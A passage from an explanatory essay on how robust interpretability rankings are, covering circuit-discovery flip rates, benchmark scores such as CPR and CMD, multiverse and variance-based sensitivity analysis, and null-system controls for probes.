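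Some of the circuits also seem too poor to report. A third of the surviving specifications selected only 10 edges, and accuracy among the smallest circuits was about 0.51, roughly the same as guessing between two names. Such a circuit can still score well on a metric that rewards damage to the model, because removing a few crucial edges may do great harm even if those edges can't do the task alone. An analyst who required the circuit to perform the task would reject it. Recomputing the flip rate with only the circuits above a minimum accuracy would show how much the poor ones affect it.

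Mahale calls the flip rate a lower bound on the rate across the field's full set of choices, since the software lacks some defensible ablations. But the flip rate is an average over the grid, so adding options that tend to agree with existing ones could lower it.

The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has preregistered a repeat on Pythia-160M, with 924 discovery runs, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. Claims about larger models could differ over more layers and components, but Mahale doesn't predict whether the flip rate would rise or fall.

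### Different edges, same behaviour

The strongest competing evidence comes from Bayat Makou and colleagues, who extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task. In this task, the model sees a sequence of words for a second time and has to supply the word that followed it the first time. They kept the discovery method fixed and varied only the input words, from rare to common, with three draws for each condition.

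The circuits differed between draws. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three draws from the same condition. But a circuit from one draw worked about as well on the test data of another, with an accuracy ratio between 0.99 and 1.02 in every model. In the four larger models, including the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the smaller, fully shared core and the full circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that discovery algorithms sample from many interchangeable circuits. If so, a change in the edges, or in a claim based on them, would not mean that the mechanism had changed.

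Mahale replies that the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* are not interchangeable. Pairs of them agreed on 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what the circuits' accuracies would produce by chance, was only 0.015. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because circuits that guess will have a kappa near zero whatever mechanism the full model uses. Mahale also doesn't state whether circuits from different seeds were judged on the same prompts, and if they weren't, low agreement would be unsurprising.

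The two studies are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one method, and their circuits in the four larger models kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Mahale combined many methods and included circuits that perform badly. Overlap between circuits isn't enough to tell whether they work alike, because a few missing components can make a large difference. For example, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes an automatically found IOI circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' circuit but had a faithfulness of 0%.

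### Standardised benchmarks

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit discovery, leaves researchers fewer choices by fixing the tasks and the corrupted prompts, on the grounds that these prompts help to define the task. It measures faithfulness at a series of circuit sizes and summarises the resulting curve with two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

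Faithfulness scores above 1 can make these two measures disagree. Suppose method A's circuits score 1.3 at every size and method B's score 0.9. A wins on CPR by 1.3 to 0.9, but B wins on CMD by 0.1 to 0.3. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on an open competition using the benchmark, suggests the measures for different purposes. It suggests CPR for finding the components that help a model do well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including what hurts its performance.

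*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) caps faithfulness at 1, so a circuit is neither rewarded nor penalized for exceeding the full model's performance. With this cap, A would lead by 1.0 to 0.9 in the example. The paper also adds a score called "kill", which measures how much performance drops when researchers ablate the circuit. Faithfulness doesn't measure whether other components would take over if the circuit were removed. When Wang and colleagues removed all the heads in GPT-2 small that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over.

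A standard benchmark makes results comparable, but its ranking may not carry over to other tasks. EAP-IG, a gradient-based method, had the best average score on the MIB benchmark. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG circuits on the copying task with circuits of equal size from ACDC, which tests edges one at a time. In the larger Pythia models, EAP-IG's circuits kept 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's kept 79% to 99%.

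The copying result also depends on ablating edges rather than nodes. Keeping every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge in the circuit raises the shared core's accuracy by 0.22 in Pythia-70M and by 0.85 in Pythia-1.4B. The IOI circuit showed the opposite effect, since switching from nodes to edges raised its score. One possible reason is that ablating more edges can also cut connections that work against the right answer, which can raise a logit difference past 100%, whereas accuracy can't exceed 100%.

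## What a sensitivity analysis has to show

A sensitivity analysis of a ranking should show which systems keep their order under the admissible alternatives, which change places, and which choices are responsible. Mahale's flip rate is an average over pairs of specifications, so it doesn't show which claims about circuits are safe to keep. Much of the procedure below comes from people who rank countries, because they also add up rescaled scores and have debated the method for longer.

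1. Write down the question and the admissible alternatives, with a reason for each, before seeing any scores.
2. Recompute the ranking while varying all the choices together.
3. Report how often each pair of systems reverses, the smallest change that reverses it, and the rank correlation for the ranking as a whole.
4. Work out how much of the variation comes from each choice.
5. Run the same measurement on systems with an obvious right order, such as a model and a damaged copy of it.
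6. Publish only the pairwise orders that survive.

### Listing the alternatives before seeing scores

Anyone who has seen the results can find a reason to leave out the inconvenient ones. Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, showed how much the omitted options can matter. They reanalysed Durante, Rae and Griskevicius's psychology study of 275 women, which had reported that fertility was related to religiosity in opposite ways for single women and women in relationships (p = 0.012).

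To get that result, Durante and colleagues had to decide which days of the cycle count as fertile, how to estimate when the next cycle starts, whether a woman who is dating counts as single, and which participants to exclude. Steegen et al. listed the reasonable options and got 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. They dropped 60 that were inconsistent and ran the analysis with each of the other 120. Only seven gave a p-value below 0.05. The p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected if there were no effect.

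Steegen et al. took their options from earlier papers by Durante and her collaborators where they could, so those researchers could hardly call the options unreasonable. Someone checking a probe benchmark can start from the datasets, classifiers and reference values that its designers have used elsewhere. But earlier use isn't enough to justify an option, as Mahale's grid of published settings showed. Short and colleagues note that such choices rarely rest on strong theory, so each option needs its own justification.

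Suppose the question is how well a linear probe can read certain properties from a model, compared with what the text alone reveals. The list might look like this:

| Choice | Vary within one analysis | Rank separately |
|---|---|---|
| Data | New splits; equally good datasets for the same property | A different kind of text |
| Classifier | Sound ways of tuning a linear probe | Linear and nonlinear probes |
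| Floor | Equally strong text classifiers | Text classifier and untrained network |
| Ceiling | Different estimates of the best possible score | Best possible score and human performance |

Options in the last column change the question, so pooling them would produce a reversal rate that is hard to interpret. Nested baselines belong in that column too, with one ranking for each floor. As in the psychology study, researchers should also remove combinations that don't make sense, such as a nonlinear probe with a ceiling estimated from linear decoders, which the probe could exceed.

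### Varying the choices together

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a guide to building indices that rank countries. It recommends varying all the uncertain choices in one Monte Carlo experiment, where each run draws every choice at random and recomputes the ranking. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, who co-wrote the handbook, had published on this approach in 2005.

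Changing one choice at a time while leaving the others at their usual values is a common but unreliable shortcut, as the two systems from the earlier example show. A scores 0.80 and 0.60 on two probes, B scores 0.70 and 0.68, and both floors are 0.50. Suppose each ceiling is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.85 to 1.00. The headrooms $h_1$ and $h_2$ then lie between 0.35 and 0.50, and B leads whenever $h_2 < 0.8\,h_1$.

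| What varies | How often B leads |
|---|---|
| Second ceiling, with the first at 1.00 | 33% |
| First ceiling, with the second at 1.00 | 0% |
| Either ceiling, with the other at 0.925 | 0% |
| Both ceilings, independently | 7% |
| Both ceilings, always equal | 0% |
| Both ceilings, in exactly opposite directions | 19% |

With the first ceiling at 1.00, B leads when $h_2$ is below 0.40, which covers a third of its range. When both ceilings vary independently, the possible pairs of headrooms form a square with sides of 0.15. B leads only in a triangle at one corner, where $h_1$ is above 0.4375 and $h_2$ is below 0.40. The triangle's share of the square is

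$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.0625 \times 0.05}{0.15^2} = 0.069$$

Changing one ceiling at a time can therefore overstate the risk of a reversal or miss it, depending on the starting point. Fixing the first ceiling at 1.00 gives A's lead on probe 1 as little weight as possible, so B overtakes A far more often than it does over the whole range. If both ceilings start in the middle of their ranges, changing either one alone never reverses the order, because B leads only when the first ceiling is high and the second is low.

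The table also shows that A's lead depends on how the ceilings vary together. If one method estimates both ceilings with the same error, they move together and A keeps its lead. If separate groups of annotators set them, it is more realistic to treat them as independent. More computation can't determine which assumption is right, so researchers have to justify their choice.

### What to report for each pair

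Suppose A leads B in the main analysis. The reversal rate over $N$ alternatives is

$$R(A,B) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[S_j(A) < S_j(B)\big]$$

where $S_j$ is the score under alternative $j$, and $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A thousand random draws would estimate the 7% in the example to within about 1.6 percentage points, at the 95% level.

A reversal rate of 7% is a share of the alternatives that someone chose to list, not the probability that B is the better system. Like the region of stability for sentence encoders, it depends on how many similar alternatives the list includes. It is safer to assign each kind of option a weight first and then divide that weight among its variants.

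Researchers also need a measure for the whole ranking. Kendall's rank correlation is convenient because, when there are no ties, it equals 1 minus twice the share of pairs that reverse. Its average over the alternatives is therefore 1 minus twice the average reversal rate. But very different patterns of reversal can produce the same average. With five systems, which form ten pairs, an average correlation of 0.90 could mean that the whole ranking reverses in 5% of the alternatives and stays the same in the rest, or that one pair swaps places in half of them while the other nine never change. Researchers should also publish the reversal rate for each pair so that readers can distinguish these cases.

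The reversal rate also doesn't show how close a system is to losing its place. Campbell and Moskovitch (2026), in *Local Stability of Rankings*, measure this by changing one item's data until its position changes. In their example, an invented university ranks first for computer science publications. It would fall to third with four fewer papers in one field, but to fourth only with 17 fewer. They call a group of similar items, like the top three here, a dense region, and argue that the exact order within one may mean little.

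For probes, researchers can calculate the smallest change in the constants or in the raw scores that would reverse the ranking. With both ceilings at 1.00, A and B tie if the second ceiling drops to 0.90 or if A's accuracy on either probe is 0.02 lower. If each accuracy comes from 1,000 separate test examples, the standard error of A's lead in the average score is about 0.029, larger than the lead itself (0.020). Sampling noise is thus a bigger threat to this ranking than the ceilings are. Researchers should redraw test examples and random seeds along with the constants, and compare each gap with the smallest reliable difference.

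### Finding the choices responsible

If a ranking is unstable, researchers need to know which choice to settle first. The OECD handbook uses two variance-based indices for this. Let $Y$ be a result of interest, such as one system's rank, and $X_i$ one of the choices. Write $X_{-i}$ for all the other choices. Then

$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\text{Var}(Y)}, \qquad S_{Ti} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid X_{-i})\big]}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

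The first-order index $S_i$ is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if researchers fixed choice $i$. The total-effect index $S_{Ti}$ is the share that would remain, on average, if they fixed every other choice. $S_{Ti}$ is larger than $S_i$ when the effect of choice $i$ depends on other choices. The choice with the highest $S_i$ is the best to fix first, and researchers can safely fix a choice at any value in its range if its $S_{Ti}$ is near zero. Both rules are easiest to interpret when the choices vary independently.

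These are the indices for the two independent ceilings in the example, calculated once for the size of A's lead and once for whether B leads:

| Source | Size of A's lead, $S_i$ | Whether B leads, $S_i$ | Whether B leads, $S_{Ti}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ceiling | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Second ceiling | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.84 |

The two ceilings affect the size of the lead separately, so their first-order indices for it add up to 1. But about 61% of the variance in the order comes from the combination of a high first ceiling and a low second one. The first ceiling matters more for the size of the lead, while the second matters slightly more for the order, so anyone defending an order should run the analysis on the order itself.

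The OECD handbook's example is the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries on eight indicators, such as patents and schooling. The analysis varied five choices for 23 countries, and the average country moved almost three places from its original rank. The table gives the sensitivity indices for this average shift, and for a second analysis of 72 countries that used only a weighted sum to aggregate the indicators.

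| Choice | $S_i$, all choices open | $S_{Ti}$, all choices open | $S_i$, weighted sum | $S_{Ti}$, weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation method | 0.245 | 0.425 | – | – |
| Leaving out an indicator | 0.148 | 0.435 | 0.135 | 0.214 |
| Which expert sets the weights | 0.068 | 0.402 | 0.202 | 0.592 |
| Weighting method | 0.038 | 0.327 | 0.212 | 0.623 |
| Normalisation | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.021 |

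In the first analysis, the first-order indices add up to only about 0.5, so varying one choice at a time would have missed about half of the variance. The choice of expert has a small first-order index but a large effect in combination with other choices.

Normalisation had almost no effect here, but the options tested were unlikely to change the ranking much. One of the three aggregation methods only counts which country does better on each indicator, so rescaling can't affect it. With a weighted sum, the options were to divide by an indicator's range or by its standard deviation, which probably imply similar weights. Headrooms, and the weights they imply, can differ much more than that, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier examples, where changing a floor or ceiling put a different system first.

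The standard way of estimating both indices takes $n(k+2)$ recalculations for $k$ choices, with $n$ in the hundreds or thousands. Five choices and an $n$ of 1,000 would take 7,000 recalculations. These need almost no compute if only the constants change, because researchers can reuse the raw probe scores. Refitting probes needs much more, so it makes sense to save the raw score for every probe, dataset and seed the first time.

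### Controls with a known answer

A ranking can be stable because every alternative measures the same irrelevant thing, which controls can reveal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for their number. The paper proposes a similar check for interpretability by running the whole analysis on networks that can't contain the mechanism in question.

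Researchers build $B$ such null systems, for example by giving the network new random weights each time, and compute

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the real system's score and $T_b$ is the score of null system $b$. With 20 null systems, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so even a small number can be enough to reach the usual threshold.

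The paper applied this to probes that read from BERT whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the word embeddings and remains after passing through layers with random weights.

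What the test shows depends on the kind of null system. For a probe on place names in Pythia-160M, the paper kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the later blocks. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, and the random blocks lowered it to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training had improved what those blocks do with the embeddings. Random rotations of the activations, which the paper also lists, suit scores that depend on single units, such as Network Dissection, but not ordinary linear probes.

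To test a ranking, researchers can apply the same formula to the gap between two systems, A and B. Suppose they make 20 pairs of untrained copies, and in three pairs A's copy leads B's by at least as much as the trained A leads the trained B. Then $\hat{p}$ is 4/21, or 0.19, and the two architectures alone could plausibly account for A's lead.

Null systems show whether a score responds to training. Checking whether it ranks systems correctly requires pairs whose correct order is clear. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) applied this check to metrics for evaluating explanations of a text classifier's decisions. Each explanation gives every word an importance score. For one film review, the sufficiency metric ranked the LIME method's explanation last of four, while a metric based on flipping the classifier's decision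 ranked it first.

To decide which metrics to trust, Chan and colleagues defined a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that explanation $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that metric $F$ ranks it higher. Nobody knows the true order of two real explanations, so the study paired each real explanation with one whose importance scores were random. Sufficiency and a related metric, comprehensiveness, did best on diagnosticity and speed combined, and the decision-flip metrics did worst.

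This test is fairly easy to pass, because a metric could reject random scores every time and still rank two serious methods in the wrong order. It also assumes that the real explanations are better than random, which may not hold for every method. For probe rankings, researchers can make the test harder by comparing a system with increasingly damaged copies of itself. Adding random noise to the activations works well because the noise can't add information about the property. The most useful copy has just enough noise to lower its score by about as much as the gap that researchers want to interpret. If the measurement can't reliably rank the original above that copy, it is too imprecise to rank the real systems.

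Researchers can also use controls to shorten the list of alternatives. If a probe or constant often ranks damaged copies above the originals, they have a good reason to drop it, and they can find this out without looking at how A compares with B. They should still fix the pass mark in advance.

### Publishing only the orders that survive

Suppose the example also includes a third system, C, with scores of 0.65 and 0.55. Both A and B beat C on both probes, so they rank above it whatever ceilings the three systems share. The order of A and B depends on the ceilings. An accurate ranking would therefore put A and B above C without ordering A and B, with a note that A leads in 93% of the cases tested. A conventional table with places one, two and three would not show that only C's place is independent of the ceilings.

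The strictest rule is to publish an order only if it holds under every alternative. The published orders are then consistent, because if A always beats B and B always beats C, then A always beats C. A softer rule, such as requiring 95% of alternatives to agree, can leave gaps. If A beats B under 95% of alternatives and B beats C under 95%, A might beat C under only 90%, so the first two orders would be published without the third, which they seem to imply.

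A soft rule could produce a cycle, but only if the threshold is low or there are many systems. Within any one ranking, at most $n-1$ of the $n$ orders in a cycle can hold, so all $n$ can reach a threshold $t$ only if $t \le (n-1)/n$. A cycle therefore requires at least 20 systems at a 95% threshold, but only three at 60%. Researchers should choose the threshold before they see the reversal rates.

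Long rankings are easier to read if they show a range of ranks for each system. The OECD handbook plots the 5th to 95th percentile of each country's rank, and Campbell and Moskovitch note that the US National Research Council has published ranges for doctoral programmes. In the handbook's example, ranks varied more in the middle than at the top or bottom. The pairwise results are still needed, because two systems' ranges can overlap even if one beats the other under every alternative. This can happen when the same choices move both systems up or down.

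### Whether enough alternatives can defeat any ranking

The objection that this procedure makes rankings impossible, because someone can always add alternatives until the order reverses, is partly right. The table shows how A's lead changes as the range for both ceilings widens.

| Range for both ceilings | How often B leads |
|---|---|
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.85 to 1.00 | 7% |
| 0.80 to 1.00 | 16% |

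Noise aside, a true ceiling can't be lower than a score that a system has already reached. If all the ceiling values this allows were equally likely, B would lead 44% of the time. This result depends heavily on the range of ceilings, so the range needs as much justification as the scores do. Independent estimates from a second team would be a much better basis for the range than a guess.

Once researchers have fixed the question, they have a limited set of alternatives to test. The OECD handbook analyzed an index of technological achievement in two ways. With the aggregation method left open, it concluded that the index would not be a robust measure. The ranking became much more stable once the handbook assumed that everyone had agreed on a weighted sum, even though it still varied the weights, the experts and the indicators. Disagreement about the aggregation method was disagreement about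 what the index should reward, such as whether strength on one indicator can make up for weakness on another. People who disagree about that should expect different rankings.

Some orders also hold across a very wide set, as A's lead over C does. A new probe could still reverse that lead, and a broader library is more likely to include a probe that favours the other system. The title of a paper by Zhang and Hardt, which Gordienko and colleagues cite, describes "inherent trade-offs between diversity and stability in multi-task benchmarks". A firm ranking is easier to get from a narrow library, but it covers less.

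The list of alternatives can also be too short if a team dismisses inconvenient options by saying they answer a different question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its framework doesn't prevent people from setting up the task to favour a preferred explanation, and only requires them to report the setup. Inviting each system's developers to propose alternatives before scoring would offer more protection, because each side has a reason to look for options the other would leave out.

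### When a stable ranking is wrong

A ranking can also stay the same under every alternative and still be wrong, as with the gene summaries that contained the answers. Recomputing a score can only reveal errors that differ between the alternatives.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes several ways an interpretability claim can fail. One is estimation error, such as results that change with the seed, dataset or settings, which a sensitivity analysis addresses directly by varying these choices. Another is a mismatch between what researchers measured and what they claim. Null systems can expose some of these mismatches, but a ranking of how readable a property is could pass every test in this section without showing whether the models use that property.

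Sometimes the measurement can't distinguish between explanations at all. The paper gives a small example in which two components each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only one of the components, whichever it is, reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly when the other is set to zero. Both circuits get perfect faithfulness scores, and changing the floor or adding test inputs would never distinguish them. Setting each component to 0 or 1 separately, and comparing the output with each circuit's prediction, shows that the network uses both components.

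A low reversal rate is a reason to keep a ranking under consideration, but it can't prove the ranking right. A high rate is more conclusive. If researchers accept that the alternatives are equally good ways to answer the same question, and A ranks first about as often as B, the scores give no good reason to prefer either.
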